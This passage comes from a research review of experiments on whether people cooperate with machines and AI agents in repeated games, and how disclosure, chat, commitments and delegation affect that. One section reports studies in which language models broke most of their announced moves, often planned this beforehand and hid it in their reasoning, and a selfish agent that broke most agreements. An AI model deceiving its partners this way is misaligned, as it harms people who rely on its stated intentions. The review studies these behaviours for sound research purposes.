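The collapse of cooperation with six humans is more worrying for disclosure. Those players knew the rule that half their community followed, and it could have sustained full cooperation if the humans had followed it too. But once somebody defected, the rule made matters worse because it led the robots to spread the defection. A retailer's agent that punished all its suppliers for one supplier's short delivery would have the same fault, however clearly the retailer published the rule. These sessions had 7 to 18 participants each, and the six-human condition had only four communities. As in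 the grim trigger experiment, everyone knew the robots' rule, so the results don't show what would have happened without disclosure.

Information about machines may also improve cooperation between people. Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied games with a fixed last round, in which players who know each other to be purely selfish should defect from the start. According to Duffy and colleagues, some participants knew the probability that their partner was a program playing tit-for-tat instead of another participant. Cooperation increased with that probability.

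The payoffs in the supplier example show why. Suppose a game lasts ten rounds, and a player's partner is either a tit-for-tat program or a person who always defects. Against the program, she earns 405 points more by cooperating until the last round than by always defecting. Against the defector, trying cooperation loses her only 15 points, because she can stop after the first round. Trying cooperation is therefore worthwhile if the chance of meeting the program is above about 4%. A selfish human partner can make the same calculation, and so has a reason to behave like the program for a while to keep a profitable exchange going. Andreoni and Miller set out to test this reputation theory, and their results support it.

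Andreoni and Miller also found that some people cooperated when they could not build reputations. Cooperation in that group did not decline even after 200 single rounds, which they take as evidence that many people are simply inclined to cooperate. The main lesson for policy disclosure is that a published rule might help when only some of the agents in a market follow it, as long as people can't easily tell those agents from the others.

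### Programs that people had to figure out

In many experiments, researchers told people they were playing against a program but didn't tell them its rule. Duffy and colleagues recount that Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan did this in 1978 with tit-for-tat. Research on extortionate programs, whose gains are a fixed multiple of the other player's, shows what people can learn about a rule without being told it.

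Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, had 60 German students each play 60 rounds against one of four programs. Two programs were extortionate. The other two were generous, meaning they never ended up with more than the human player. The students didn't know they were playing a program or which one it was. According to *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, which reanalyses the data, they learned only that they would play many rounds against an opponent.

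A student would have earned the most against any of the four programs by always cooperating, but students cooperated 68% of the time with generous programs and only 34% with extortionate ones. By the last ten rounds, a third of those facing extortion refused to cooperate at all. Against the stronger extortionate program, cooperating ten percentage points less often cost a student about 1.1 cents a round and the program 2.9 cents. More than half of the students said afterwards that a wish for equality had affected their decisions. The generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones.

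Wang and colleagues reused the stronger program of each kind in an experiment with 256 students. They told some students that they would play a "fixed computer program" and others only that they would play a "fixed opponent", but they told none of them the rule. The table compares Hilbe and colleagues' results with those of the students who knew they faced a program and played 500 rounds.

| Experiment | What players knew | Rounds | Cooperation with extortion | Cooperation with generosity |
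|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbe and colleagues | That they had an opponent | 60 | 34% | 68% |
| Wang and colleagues | That the opponent was a fixed program | 500 | 68% | 65% |

In the longer experiment, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 points a round and the generous one 2.26, while mutual cooperation would have earned each player 3. People facing the extortionate program cooperated just as much as those facing the generous one, but earned about 1.65 points a round instead of 2.75. Their cooperation rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100.

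Here, telling people that they faced a program raised cooperation, the reverse of the usual machine penalty. It made people more tolerant, in that they were more willing to cooperate after the program had just defected. Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine. Telling people only that their opponent's strategy was fixed was not enough to raise cooperation, although in theory a fixed strategy makes resistance pointless. Perhaps people doubted that a human opponent would never give way.

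Disclosing an extortionate rule could increase or decrease cooperation. People would see at once that cooperating is profitable, which took Wang and colleagues' students hundreds of rounds to learn. But they would also see that the program always takes the larger share, and those who mind that might refuse sooner. Wang and colleagues raise, but do not answer, the related question of whether people find the profitable response faster when they know their opponent's strategy is fixed.

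Some researchers tell participants in general terms how a machine behaves, but don't give its rule. In *Exploiting the machine*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025) used an artificial agent that acts as a human would and plays on behalf of a human. In single rounds, people were as likely to cooperate with the agent as with another person. In repeated games with a fixed end, they cooperated less with the agent than with a person, and were more likely to defect while expecting it to cooperate. Karpus and colleagues found the same pattern in single rounds in the United States. A description such as "it plays like a person" seems to reassure people that the machine will cooperate without telling them how it will respond if they defect, so it may encourage those who are willing to exploit a machine.

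The kind of algorithm may matter too. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) had people play against learning algorithms that either mimicked human players or maximised profit. A theoretical threshold for cooperation predicted people's behaviour better when they played against the profit-maximising algorithms. But according to Duffy and colleagues, these players did not know exactly what strategies the algorithms used, so they too had to form their own beliefs about the machine. Anwar and Georgalos instead let people chat with a language model, which could state its plans in its own words.

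### How far people can reason from a rule

Duffy and colleagues' participants had all passed a quiz on the rule, grim trigger, and the screen reminded them of it, so misreading it can't account for most of their mistakes. Many of them couldn't reliably weigh 45 extra points now against 45 fewer in each of an unknown number of later rounds.

The researchers explain this with a model of inattention. A person arrives with a default view of how well cooperation usually pays, drawn from life outside the laboratory. She then tries to work out how well it pays in this game, and gets an answer that contains some error. Her final estimate is a weighted average of the two:

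estimate = λ × (worked-out value) + (1 − λ) × (default value)

The weight λ is close to 1 for someone who reasons precisely and close to 0 for someone whose calculations are mostly noise. At δ = 0.4, cooperating is worth 15 points less than defecting, but a person might assume by default that it is worth 30 points more. If she calculates the difference correctly and λ is 0.8, her estimate is −6 and she defects. With the same calculation and a λ of 0.5, her estimate is +7.5 and she cooperates, although she has read the same rule.

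To test the model, Duffy and colleagues gave everyone seven trick questions that measure whether people stop to think before answering. Among online workers who got more than four right, raising δ from 0.1 to 0.7 increased the chance of cooperating by 63 percentage points, compared with 33 points among the rest. The gap was smaller among students, with increases of 73 points for higher scorers and 62 for lower scorers. Lower scorers were more likely to cooperate if they described themselves as patient, while patience made no clear difference to higher scorers. This fits the idea that people who can't work out what a rule implies rely on their general outlook, though the scores are only correlated with behaviour.

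The same disclosure can therefore affect readers differently. A sales manager with a spreadsheet will respond to the retailer's rule much as theory predicts, including by exploiting it where that is profitable. A small supplier who reads the rule once may keep dealing with the agent as she deals with everyone else. If she assumes that machines are unreliable, even a good rule may not change her mind.

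Grim trigger is also about as simple as a conditional rule can be. The stronger extortionate program in Hilbe and colleagues' experiment defects in the first round, then cooperates with a probability of 69% if both players cooperated in the previous round, 54% if only the human did, and zero otherwise. A company could disclose this rule in one sentence, but it looks like a slightly less generous version of tit-for-tat, and a reader would need some algebra to discover that the program gains three times as much as the human player. A language model or a learning algorithm such as S++ has no comparably short rule to disclose.

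For such machines, a company might do better to disclose consequences, for instance how much suppliers who always ship in full and suppliers who ship short have each earned from the agent over a year. For grim trigger at δ = 0.8, the figures would be 375 points for shipping in full and 240 for shipping short, a comparison that takes no reasoning. Participants in Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' study ignored general advice to treat the bot as if it were human, but that advice came without figures.

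## Experiments in which the machine states its intentions in conversation

A language model can tell people in its own words what it intends to do, though it has no short rule to publish. Such a statement is cheap talk if nobody checks it. Experiments in which machines converse with people therefore test whether an unverified statement of policy is enough to restore cooperation, but only roughly, because the machines usually do much more than state a policy.

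### Scripted messages

The idea goes back to Crandall and colleagues, who began by pairing people with S++, the learning algorithm that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues later used. Across four repeated games, people and S++ reached mutual cooperation in fewer than 30% of rounds, and people did not cooperate consistently with each other either. The researchers then built S#, a version that attached messages to each of the strategies S++ switches between. S# could propose a plan or threaten a partner who departed from one, and it considered the partner's proposals when choosing its next strategy.

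In the final study, 66 volunteers played three repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma, on screens that hid who their partner was. Mutual cooperation roughly doubled when players could send messages, both between people and S# and between two people. S# sent more threats and hostile messages than people did, while people sent more praise. S# usually did what it proposed, because its messages came from the strategy it was following, whereas many people broke their word. Crandall and colleagues estimated that human pairs could have done nearly as well as pairs of S# programs if people had kept their promises and continued to cooperate once cooperation was established.

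Since participants didn't know whether their partner was a machine, the study can't show whether messages make up for the effect of disclosing that it is one. An earlier version of S# sent messages but ignored the replies. In a game where two players took turns picking blocks from a shared set, it earned substantially more with human partners when it could send messages. A machine's messages can apparently help without any negotiation, although these included offers and threats as well as descriptions of what the machine would do.

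### Chatting with a language model before playing

Anwar and Georgalos told people that their partner was an AI chatbot and let it talk freely. The 234 participants, at two British universities, each played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which the probability of continuing after each round was 0.8. Each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the other player earned nothing. Three groups played against GPT-5.2, and a fourth group played against other participants.

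| Partner | Chat | People | Cooperation, all games | Cooperation, last three games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | None | 54 | 49% | 55% |
| AI | Once, before each game | 72 | 84% | 84% |
| AI | Before every round | 54 | 85% | 83% |
| Human | Before every round | 54 | 76% | 80% |

A single chat raised cooperation with the AI by 35 points, and chatting before every round added less than one more point. In Dvorak and Fehrler's earlier experiment between humans, whose design Anwar and Georgalos adopted, chatting every round added a further 11 points. Extra conversation probably helps people restore cooperation after a defection, but this AI rarely defected first. When cooperation broke down in the two groups that chatted with it, the person had defected first in 82% to 95% of cases.

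With chat before every round, people cooperated 8 points more with the AI than with another person, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.051). The gap fell to 3 points in the last three games. So there was no machine penalty when people could chat. But no group of humans played each other without chat, so it is unclear whether there would have been a penalty without it.

The groups also differed in other ways. The two groups that chatted with the AI were in Lancaster and the other two in Birmingham, and human pairs had 40 seconds per chat instead of 120. The change of university could explain the 8-point gap, but probably not the 35-point effect.

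The chat effect is surprisingly large at δ = 0.8, where learning the partner's policy should change few decisions. With these payoffs, a person who thinks the AI plays either grim trigger or always defect should cooperate if she gives grim trigger at least a 27% chance. The AI opened with cooperation in almost every game, whether or not it could chat. Yet without chat, about 40% of people played as if their policy was to always defect.

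Some of them may have deeply distrusted the AI. Others may have expected it to cooperate whatever they did, in which case always defecting would earn 185 points in an average game, compared with 150 for always cooperating. Against tit-for-tat, always defecting earns only 105. An AI that announces tit-for-tat corrects both beliefs, because it promises to cooperate and threatens to retaliate.

People who couldn't chat learned to cooperate more with experience, but slowly. Both players cooperated in 34% of rounds in the first three games and 52% in the last three. When people chatted once before each game, both players cooperated in 79% of rounds in the first three games.

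### What the AI announced and whether it kept to it

Anwar and Georgalos sorted all the messages with a fixed set of text-matching rules, which they checked against human coding. The table shows how often the AI and the people playing against it sent each kind of message in a chat.

| Statement | AI, one chat | People, one chat | AI, every round | People, every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any rule for the game | 98% | 21% | 80% | 3% |
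| Tit-for-tat | 51% | 4% | 51% | 1% |
| Grim trigger | 17% | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| Conditional rule with the details left open | 28% | 7% | 26% | 1% |
| Threat to punish defection | 95% | 11% | 64% | 2% |

The AI therefore disclosed a conditional policy nearly every time, without anyone having to ask for its code. It mostly did what it said. In the group that chatted every round, when the AI announced tit-for-tat, its next move was consistent with that policy in 390 of 436 cases (89%). In the group that chatted once, players who announced tit-for-tat, nearly all of them the AI, followed it for the whole game in 90% of games.

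Most of these cases were easy, though, because tit-for-tat prescribes the same moves as unconditional cooperation until somebody defects. Players followed through much less often after a defection. In the group that chatted every round, there were 108 cases in which a player whose partner had just defected threatened to punish defection. The player then defected in only half of them.

The paper's abstract describes this as people carrying out their threats only about half the time. But the appendix implies that people made only about 14 of the 558 threats in that group, so the figure mostly reflects the AI's behavior. Some of these threats may also not have been bluffs. If the AI had just been cheated and wrote that it would cooperate now but defect if cheated again, its cooperation would probably count as a failure to punish.

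An AI that punishes less often than it threatens to doesn't harm the person who trusts it, but it leaves its owner open to exploitation. Suppose it punishes each defection in the next round half the time. A person who always defects would then average 145 points a game, only 5 less than by cooperating. If it punished less than about 44% of the time, always defecting would earn more points than cooperating. People who heard the AI's threats but didn't know its record had more reason to cooperate than people who knew both. A retailer whose agent is more forgiving than its stated rule might therefore lose cooperation by publishing the agent's record.

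### What else happens in a chat

The chat did more than announce the AI's policy. When the AI chatted with people once before a game, it almost always made a promise, discussed the payoffs 78% of the time and proposed a joint plan about half the time. People also made promises in 39% of these chats, and may have cooperated because they had given their word. So the 35 points combine the effects of hearing the AI's policy, reaching an agreement, getting advice about the game and having some social contact.

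Anwar and Georgalos suggest that for deployed agents, being transparent about strategy and then following it may matter more than rich conversation. But the human pairs in their experiment cooperated 76% of the time, even though their messages had a median length of two words, only 3% of the messages stated a rule, and none mentioned punishment. This gives some reason to doubt the suggestion, since a bare agreement seems to be enough for many people, at least with a human partner whose reactions they can guess.

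An experiment could isolate the effect of announcing a policy by telling all participants that they face the same AI and having them read one message from it, with no chance to reply. One group's message would propose that both players cooperate. A second group's message would add that the AI will copy the participant's last move. The difference in cooperation between these groups would be the effect of the announcement. A third group could read the second message along with the experimenters' assurance that it is true, and comparing this group with the second would measure the effect of verification. Tulli and colleagues' team game, in which some agents explained their strategy, came closer to this design. The explanations had no detectable effect on cooperation, but the experiment was small.

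Anwar and Georgalos summarise two other studies relevant to whether people believe what a machine says it will do. Niszczota, Grzegorczyk and Pastukhov (2025) found that communication also increases cooperation with language models in single-round games, where players cannot retaliate later. Bogliacino, Buonanno and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in times of AI*, found that AI-generated promises were more frequent than human ones but that people believed each one less, and overall trust was about the same. If people discount a machine's promises in this way, verification could make them more credible, particularly when an agent makes only one.

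### Fair, cooperative and selfish agents

Everyone in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment met the same, mostly honest AI, whereas Wang and colleagues varied the agent's character in their study of 1,152 Chinese students. Each student played the prisoner's dilemma ten times, each time with a new partner. Before each game, each player sent two messages. Mutual cooperation earned each player 70 points and mutual defection 40, while a lone defector got 80 and the partner 10.

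The agents all ran on GPT-4 and differed only in a short description of their character. The cooperative agent was told to maximise both players' payoffs, and the selfish one only its own. The fair agent was told to care about fairness while giving its own interests some priority. All of them were told to write persuasive messages, but none were told to make or break promises.

*Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, gives the detailed results for the half of the students who knew whether their partners were machines.

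| Partner | Rounds with an agreement to cooperate | Agreements people broke | Agreements the agent broke | People's cooperation, relative to human partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 76% | 45% | – | – |
| Fair agent | 88% | 57% | 10% | −4 points (not significant) |
| Cooperative agent | 81% | 68% | 0% | −17 points |
| Selfish agent | 80% | 79% | 72% | −27 points |

The three kinds of agent reached agreements about equally often, so their stated intentions can't explain much of the difference in how people treated them. Their conduct differed far more, and people presumably learned over ten rounds that a selfish agent's promises meant little. But people didn't simply reward reliability, since the agent that never broke a promise got less cooperation than the one that broke a tenth of its promises.

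The cooperative agent seems to have failed because people exploited it. They broke 68% of their agreements with it, even though it always kept its own and a player who was sure that her partner would cooperate could gain only 10 points by defecting, worth about 0.6 yuan. People rated it as more trustworthy, more likeable and even fairer than the fair agent, but as less intelligent. Across all the agents, perceived intelligence predicted cooperation, but perceived trustworthiness did not. When asked how much other participants cooperated with the cooperative agent, some people expected exploitation and others expected reciprocity.

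Wang and colleagues suggest that the fair agent did better because it behaved more like a person, willing to cooperate but ready to withdraw if its partner might not. Experts who read its reasoning attributed most of its broken promises to fear of being cheated or of ending up with less than its partner. This readiness to withdraw can't have worked as a deterrent as it does in tit-for-tat, because nobody met the same partner twice. At most, it gave people a reason to sound sincere in their messages. If the explanation is right, people cooperated because they felt such an agent deserved it, or because they saw others cooperate.

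The evidence that the fair agent succeeded is weaker than the evidence that the cooperative agent failed. Among students who knew what their partners were, the sessions with humans, cooperative agents and selfish agents all took place in Kunming, while those with fair agents took place in Xi'an. Differences between the cities could therefore have affected the fair agent's near-parity with humans, but not the 17-point penalty for the cooperative agent.

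The other half of the students knew only that their partners might be humans or machines. Among them, the fair agent's 4-point lead over the cooperative one was not statistically significant. Its lead in the first half was 13 points. The two agents again played in different cities, and Wang and colleagues describe their findings as correlational. The safer lesson is Deroy's warning about machines that cooperate no matter what, and it would be a mistake to conclude that a company should have its agent break the occasional promise.

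### Whether language models do what they say

The same study shows that an unverified promise can reveal very little. Suppose half the purchasing agents in a market had the cooperative description and half the selfish one, and a supplier and one of these agents have just agreed to cooperate. Since the two kinds reach agreements almost equally often, the chance that she is dealing with a cooperative agent rises only from 50% to 50.4%. Both kinds run on the same model, and the paragraph that determines whether an agent keeps its agreements is in a prompt she can't see.

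Direct tests of language models also found large gaps between stated intentions and actions. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in six single-round games for groups of three to five. One was a public goods game, and another had players share a lake whose fish stock collapses if they catch too many. Each model received a public announcement of its own move and those of the other players, then chose privately what to do. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. In the games with only two options, they took more than 70% of the chances to gain by doing so. In most cases, the models didn't acknowledge in their written reasoning that they were breaking a promise.

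The 56.6% figure probably overstates how often models would break promises of their own. The researchers assigned the announcements, covering every possible combination, so a model often had to either follow a plan it would never have proposed or be counted as breaking a promise. A model that writes its own announcement can avoid this conflict by announcing what it already plans to do, although Shi and colleagues argue that models which depart from assigned announcements would probably depart from their own as well. Newer models have appeared since these tests.

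Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, removed the first of these problems. Three models played six games in groups over ten rounds, and in every round each model wrote down a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and depart from nearly all of its announcements in another. When a model departed from its announcement, it had usually planned to do so before hearing from the others. This was true in over 90% of cases under the conditions with the most deception.

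This makes it risky to generalise from GPT-5.2's good record in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment. Their game gave the AI a reason to be honest, since against a person who played tit-for-tat it earned 150 points on average by always cooperating and only 105 by always defecting. The game also limited the harm from a lie, because a person who believed a false promise would lose 17 points in the first round and could then stop cooperating. In Wang and colleagues' single-round games, a person who made the same mistake lost 30 points and met a new partner in the next game.

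An unverified statement is therefore most useful to a supplier who deals with the agent every week and can compare what it says with what it pays. A supplier with one large order to fill has no such record and would gain more from verification. A past record may also mislead if the retailer switches models, since Shi and colleagues found that some models treated announcements as binding commitments while others treated them as cheap talk. When different models played together, this difference led to payoff gaps that appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

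## Experiments with binding commitments and revealed records among people

A retailer that publishes a verified rule for its purchasing agent both binds itself to the rule and lets the supplier read it. Experiments among people help separate the effects of binding and disclosure. They also mostly avoid the machine penalty, because nearly every partner is a person or a program that earns money for a person.

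### Showing a partner's past record

An experiment at Ohio State University tested how people play when they can read a partner's record but the partner can still make any move. In it, 264 students played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moved first and the other responded, much as a supplier ships goods and a retailer then pays. If both players cooperated, each earned 7 points that round, and if both defected, each earned 4. If only one defected, the defector earned 12 and the other player earned nothing.

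Each student played five of these games, then five more with new partners. In half of the sessions, both players in the later games could see each other's complete record from the first five. In the other half, only second movers could see their partner's record. During the first five games, the students didn't know that anyone would see their choices, so they had no reason to play in a way that would make their records look better.

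The reputation theory that Andreoni and Miller tested predicts that showing these records will destroy cooperation. A record of cheating earlier partners would expose a selfish player who is only pretending to play tit-for-tat, and new partners would then defect from the start. The table shows the effect on first movers' trust.

| First movers | Opened most games with cooperation, games 1–5 | Games 6–10 |
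|---|---|---|
| Could not see records in games 6–10 | 52% | 65% |
| Could see records in games 6–10 | 61% | 87% |

Trust rose by 25 points with records and 12 without, so the records seem to have added about 13 points. Cooperation over all ten rounds was also higher with records, but the difference was borderline significant (p = 0.063 for first movers and 0.071 for second movers). Most of the gain came from distrustful people. Among first movers who had usually opened by defecting, 73% switched to usually opening by cooperating when they could read records, compared with 32% when they could not.

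The researchers propose that people guess how long a partner will keep playing tit-for-tat and plan to defect just before that, rather than reasoning backwards from the last round. Even fairly pessimistic guesses can then support a lot of cooperation. Suppose a first mover thinks there is a one in six chance that her partner plans to defect throughout, and that each later stopping point is a little less likely than the one before. With these payoffs, she should still cooperate for eight rounds. Someone who refuses to start cooperating must be more pessimistic than that, and seeing a record of her partner often cooperating can correct her beliefs. The researchers asked too few participants about their beliefs to confirm this explanation, and they could not rule out that fairness played a part.

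Records didn't always help. First movers who were already trusting cooperated much less when the record showed that their partner usually refused to cooperate. The records also predicted behaviour badly, which is another reason to prefer a verified policy to an agent's payment history. Among second movers whose visible records showed them refusing cooperation or abandoning it partway, only 26% mostly refused it in the later games, and 55% were in the most cooperative group.

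In earlier experiments with single-round games, Schwartz and colleagues (2000), Camera and Casari (2009), and Gong and Yang (2010) found more cooperation when people could see a partner's history, but Duffy and Ochs (2009) did not. People in those experiments knew that later partners would see their moves, so some may have cooperated to protect their record.

At Ohio State, information increased cooperation mainly by reassuring pessimists. It might also reassure people who doubt that a machine will cooperate. But lower expectations explained less than half of the machine penalty among Karpus and colleagues' American participants. A perfect record of cooperation would do little to stop someone who already expects the machine to cooperate and intends to exploit it.

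### Commitments that others see imperfectly

Unlike a record, a commitment prevents its owner from changing course. In Bagwell's theory, a commitment could lose all its value if others observe it with even a small error. Huck and Müller tested this by having students in Berlin play a game in which the first mover could choose a bold or a modest option.

If the first mover was bold and the second mover gave way, the first earned 4.80 German marks and the second 2.40. If the second mover resisted, they earned only 1.60 and 0.80, respectively. If the first mover was modest and the second mover replied in her own best interest, they earned 3.20 and 4.80. A first mover whose choice is visible should therefore be bold. But if there is any chance that the second mover hears the wrong choice, the only equilibrium without random choices has the first mover being modest and the second mover ignoring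 what she hears.

Participants drew numbered chips from an urn to determine when the errors occurred. In one version, 1 chip in 100 led the experimenters to write the wrong choice on the envelope they passed to the second mover, and in another, 10 in 100 did. No participant faced the same opponent twice.

| Accuracy of the report | First movers | Bold in the first round | Bold in the last round |
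|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, five rounds | 20 | 75% | 70% |
| 99%, five rounds | 20 | 65% | 95% |
| 90%, five rounds | 20 | 35% | 70% |
| 90%, ten rounds | 11 | 27% | 82% |

When 10% of reports were wrong, most first movers began by choosing the modest option, as Bagwell's argument predicts. They switched to the bold option because second movers treated the reports as accurate. After a report that the first mover had been bold, second movers resisted in only 16 of 212 cases (7.5%). They resisted slightly more often, in about 10% of cases, when they could see the choice itself. Huck and Müller think first movers in the error-free version sometimes chose the modest option because they were bored.

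The last-round figures of 95% and 82% are compatible with the mixed equilibrium that van Damme and Hurkens favoured, in which first movers are bold 99% and 90% of the time. Too few second movers received a report of modesty to test what that equilibrium predicts for them. Huck and Müller also suggest that moving first may in itself help a player get her way, in which case the reports account for only part of the effect.

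This result is encouraging for the retailer because it suggests that an audit can be useful without being perfect. It also suggests that companies deciding whether to commit may need experience before they believe an imperfect audit will help them. But participants knew the exact error rate and drew the chips themselves, whereas a supplier has to guess how often an auditor is wrong, and a dishonest retailer will try to make the auditor wrong more often. Giving way to a bold first mover was also the second mover's most profitable reply, so the experiment provides some evidence about whether people believe a commitment but none about whether they would exploit a partner who had committed to cooperate.

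### Binding conditional offers

Reischmann (2015), in *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, tested a mechanism that lets everyone make binding conditional commitments. He had 195 people play for 20 rounds in fixed groups of five. In each round, every player could keep 10 points or put them into a shared project. Each contribution gave 6 points to all five players, including the contributor. A player who contributed lost 4 points on net, but each player earned 30 points if everyone contributed, compared with 10 if nobody did.

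In some groups, players chose whether to contribute. In the others, each player either offered to contribute only if at least k others did, choosing k from 0 to 4, or refused. A computer then found the largest set of players whose conditions were all met and took their points. For example, all five players contributed if each required four others, but nobody contributed if three players required three others and two refused.

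The table shows the share of players who contributed in the second half of the game. In the second version, each player had a 20% chance of getting nothing from the project and didn't know which other players would get nothing. The figures for that version count only players who could benefit.

| Version | Simple choice | Conditional offers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone benefits from the project | 60% | 93% |
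| Some players may not benefit | 53% | 81% |

Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.008) but took time to appear. The device had little effect in the early rounds when everyone benefited, but contributions then declined in the groups without it and rose in the groups with it.

A conditional offer makes it safe to try cooperating. If a player offers to contribute only when at least one other player does, she gets at least 12 points whenever the computer takes her 10, compared with the 10 she would have if nobody contributed. Only an unconditional offer can leave her with 6. With the simple choice, a player who hopes that others will contribute has to risk 4 points to find out whether they will. In a program game, FairBot protects its owner much as a conditional offer does.

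Players made their offers at the same time, so they couldn't see each other's current offers, although from the second round the screen showed all the earlier ones. A computer matched the offers, using a rule set in advance for cases where several outcomes satisfied everyone's conditions. Gudmundsson and Hougaard's smart contracts would also need such a rule. The gain in the second half therefore came from combining binding offers with a trusted program that matched them, and players did not need to work out each other's intentions.

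The device doesn't eliminate free riding in a group. If four players each offer to contribute only if three others do, and the fifth refuses, the fifth earns 34 points and the rest earn 24. This arrangement is stable because if any of the four drops out, the other three keep their points instead of contributing. In the version where everyone benefited, at least four players contributed in every group in each of the last four rounds. In the other version, cooperation fell sharply at the end, when some players tried to free ride in groups that needed every offer.

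Players also didn't always adjust their offers as theory assumed. Reischmann's model assumes people switch to offers that leave them no worse off now and can't make them contribute in a worse outcome later. Only 41% to 53% of offers met both conditions, although every group that settled on an outcome reached an efficient one.

Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos (2019) extended the idea to contributions of any size. In *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods*, each player sent two messages offering to give a certain amount if total contributions reached a certain level. When players knew each other's payoffs, almost 80% of outcomes were efficient, meaning no change could have made one player better off without hurting another. Contributions were again higher than with simple voluntary giving.

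A device like this could be especially useful between a person and a machine, because with only two players nobody can free ride. As with Gudmundsson and Hougaard's contracts, the supplier needn't trust the purchasing agent and can't exploit it. But Reischmann's participants knew they were playing with other people. They also had to trust only a laboratory computer that controlled all the points. They might be less willing to make offers to a machine, or to trust a device supplied by the machine's owner.

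Laboratory players also can't leave the game. *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (Song and Han, 2025) uses a computer model of evolving players who can. The option to leave made players more willing to accept a joint commitment, but most then left instead of cooperating. Rewarding only those who stayed and cooperated produced more cooperation than rewarding everyone who did not defect, including those who left. A contract between a supplier and a retailer's agent would need to specify whether cancelling an order counts as keeping the agreement.

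### Choosing a program to play in one's place

People can also bind themselves by handing their decisions to a program. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) studied this in a game about avoiding a shared loss. Six players started with 40 units each and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's contributions reached 120, everyone kept what they had left. If not, there was a 90% chance that everyone lost it all.

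Some participants chose one of five programs to play for them. Three of these each gave a fixed amount in every round. The fourth gave only when the others had given little in the previous round, and the fifth only when they had given enough. Other participants set a program's responses themselves. Nobody could change a program once the game began.

| Who made the contributions | Groups | Groups that reached the target |
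|---|---|---|
| People | 12 | 67% |
| Programs that people had chosen | 15 | 87% |
| Programs that people had adjusted | 8 | 88% |
| Three people and three programs | 16 | 69% |

Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that the programs worked as commitment devices. Their owners could not give in to temptation halfway through, or stop contributing because somebody else had let them down. The evidence is thin. The first three rows contain only 35 groups, so differences of this size could easily arise by chance, and the groups of people came from an earlier experiment.

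Players could not see which programs the others had chosen, and they watched the programs' contributions only after making their single decision. Any benefit must therefore have come from binding themselves, not from seeing each other's choices. An earlier version of the study, *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021), proposes that telling players which programs the others have chosen might help the remaining groups succeed, as pledges have done in similar games. It also reports that most participants would rather have played the game themselves, despite the programs' better results.

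A larger experiment produced less favourable results for delegation. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025), 460 people played in groups of four with a target of 80 units and a 50% risk of loss. They then played an unannounced second game, and those using programs could revise them before it began.

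People who used programs contributed in more rounds than people who played for themselves, but their groups did not succeed more often. When players could give any whole number from 0 to 4, 91% of the groups without programs reached the target, a significantly higher share than among groups with programs. People could adjust their contributions as the total grew, while the programs missed or overshot the target. When players had only three possible contributions, groups using programs gave an average of 92 units in the first game and 80 in the second, after the owners had revised their programs.

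Terrucha and colleagues describe the first game as a binding pledge and an honest signal of each player's intentions. After failed first games, people using programs tended to raise their contributions, while some groups playing for themselves with three options gave up because of free riders. Here too, players saw contributions but not the programs behind them, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when people can read each other's rules.

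The benefit of delegation seems to come from having to choose a complete policy before play starts, and may not depend on the machine. *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2019) found that people programmed self-driving cars to be more cooperative than they were when driving themselves, because programming made the immediate selfish reward less prominent. The experiments had 1,225 volunteers, according to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019). In related work discussed by Fernández Domingos and colleagues, de Melo and his co-authors found that people acted more fairly through programs, and just as fairly when they only stated in advance what they would do in each situation.

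Suppliers should not infer from this that purchasing agents will be generous. Fernández Domingos and colleagues also cite several experiments on negotiation and trading in which people designed agents that were more selfish than people usually are in person. A retailer's agent is more like those agents than like a program for averting a shared disaster. Automation can also weaken cooperation between the people who use it. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado and colleagues (2023) had people steer robotic cars over the internet and found that autonomous safety systems could erode the drivers' habit of taking turns to give way.

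Except in the mixed groups, the programs in the collective-risk games earned money for a participant. Von Schenk and colleagues showed that people treat a machine more generously when they know a person receives its earnings, so results from delegation may not apply to a machine whose earnings seem to go to nobody.

The mixed groups in Fernández Domingos and colleagues' experiment come closest to a person facing an AI. The three programs in each mixed group came from groups that had reached the target. The researchers told the human players that the programs would behave like people, but not which players were programs. In the groups that failed, 80% of the people believed afterwards that humans had contributed more than the programs, though the programs had given very slightly more. In the groups that succeeded, 48% believed this, though the programs had given about 8% more. Labelling each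 player's contributions would have corrected the mistake, but it would also have revealed which players were programs.

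## Simulations in which AI agents read each other's rules

In the collective-risk experiments, people who handed their decisions to programs could not read the programs that other players chose. Researchers have studied readable programs mostly in simulations where every player is a program. These simulations test how accurately programs can read a rule, and which rules do well once all the players can read them.

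### The 2013 tournament

In 2013, members of the online forum LessWrong held a prisoner's dilemma tournament in which each program received its opponent's source code. The announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, included a short sample entry that ran the opponent's code against a program that always cooperates, then made the same move the opponent had made.

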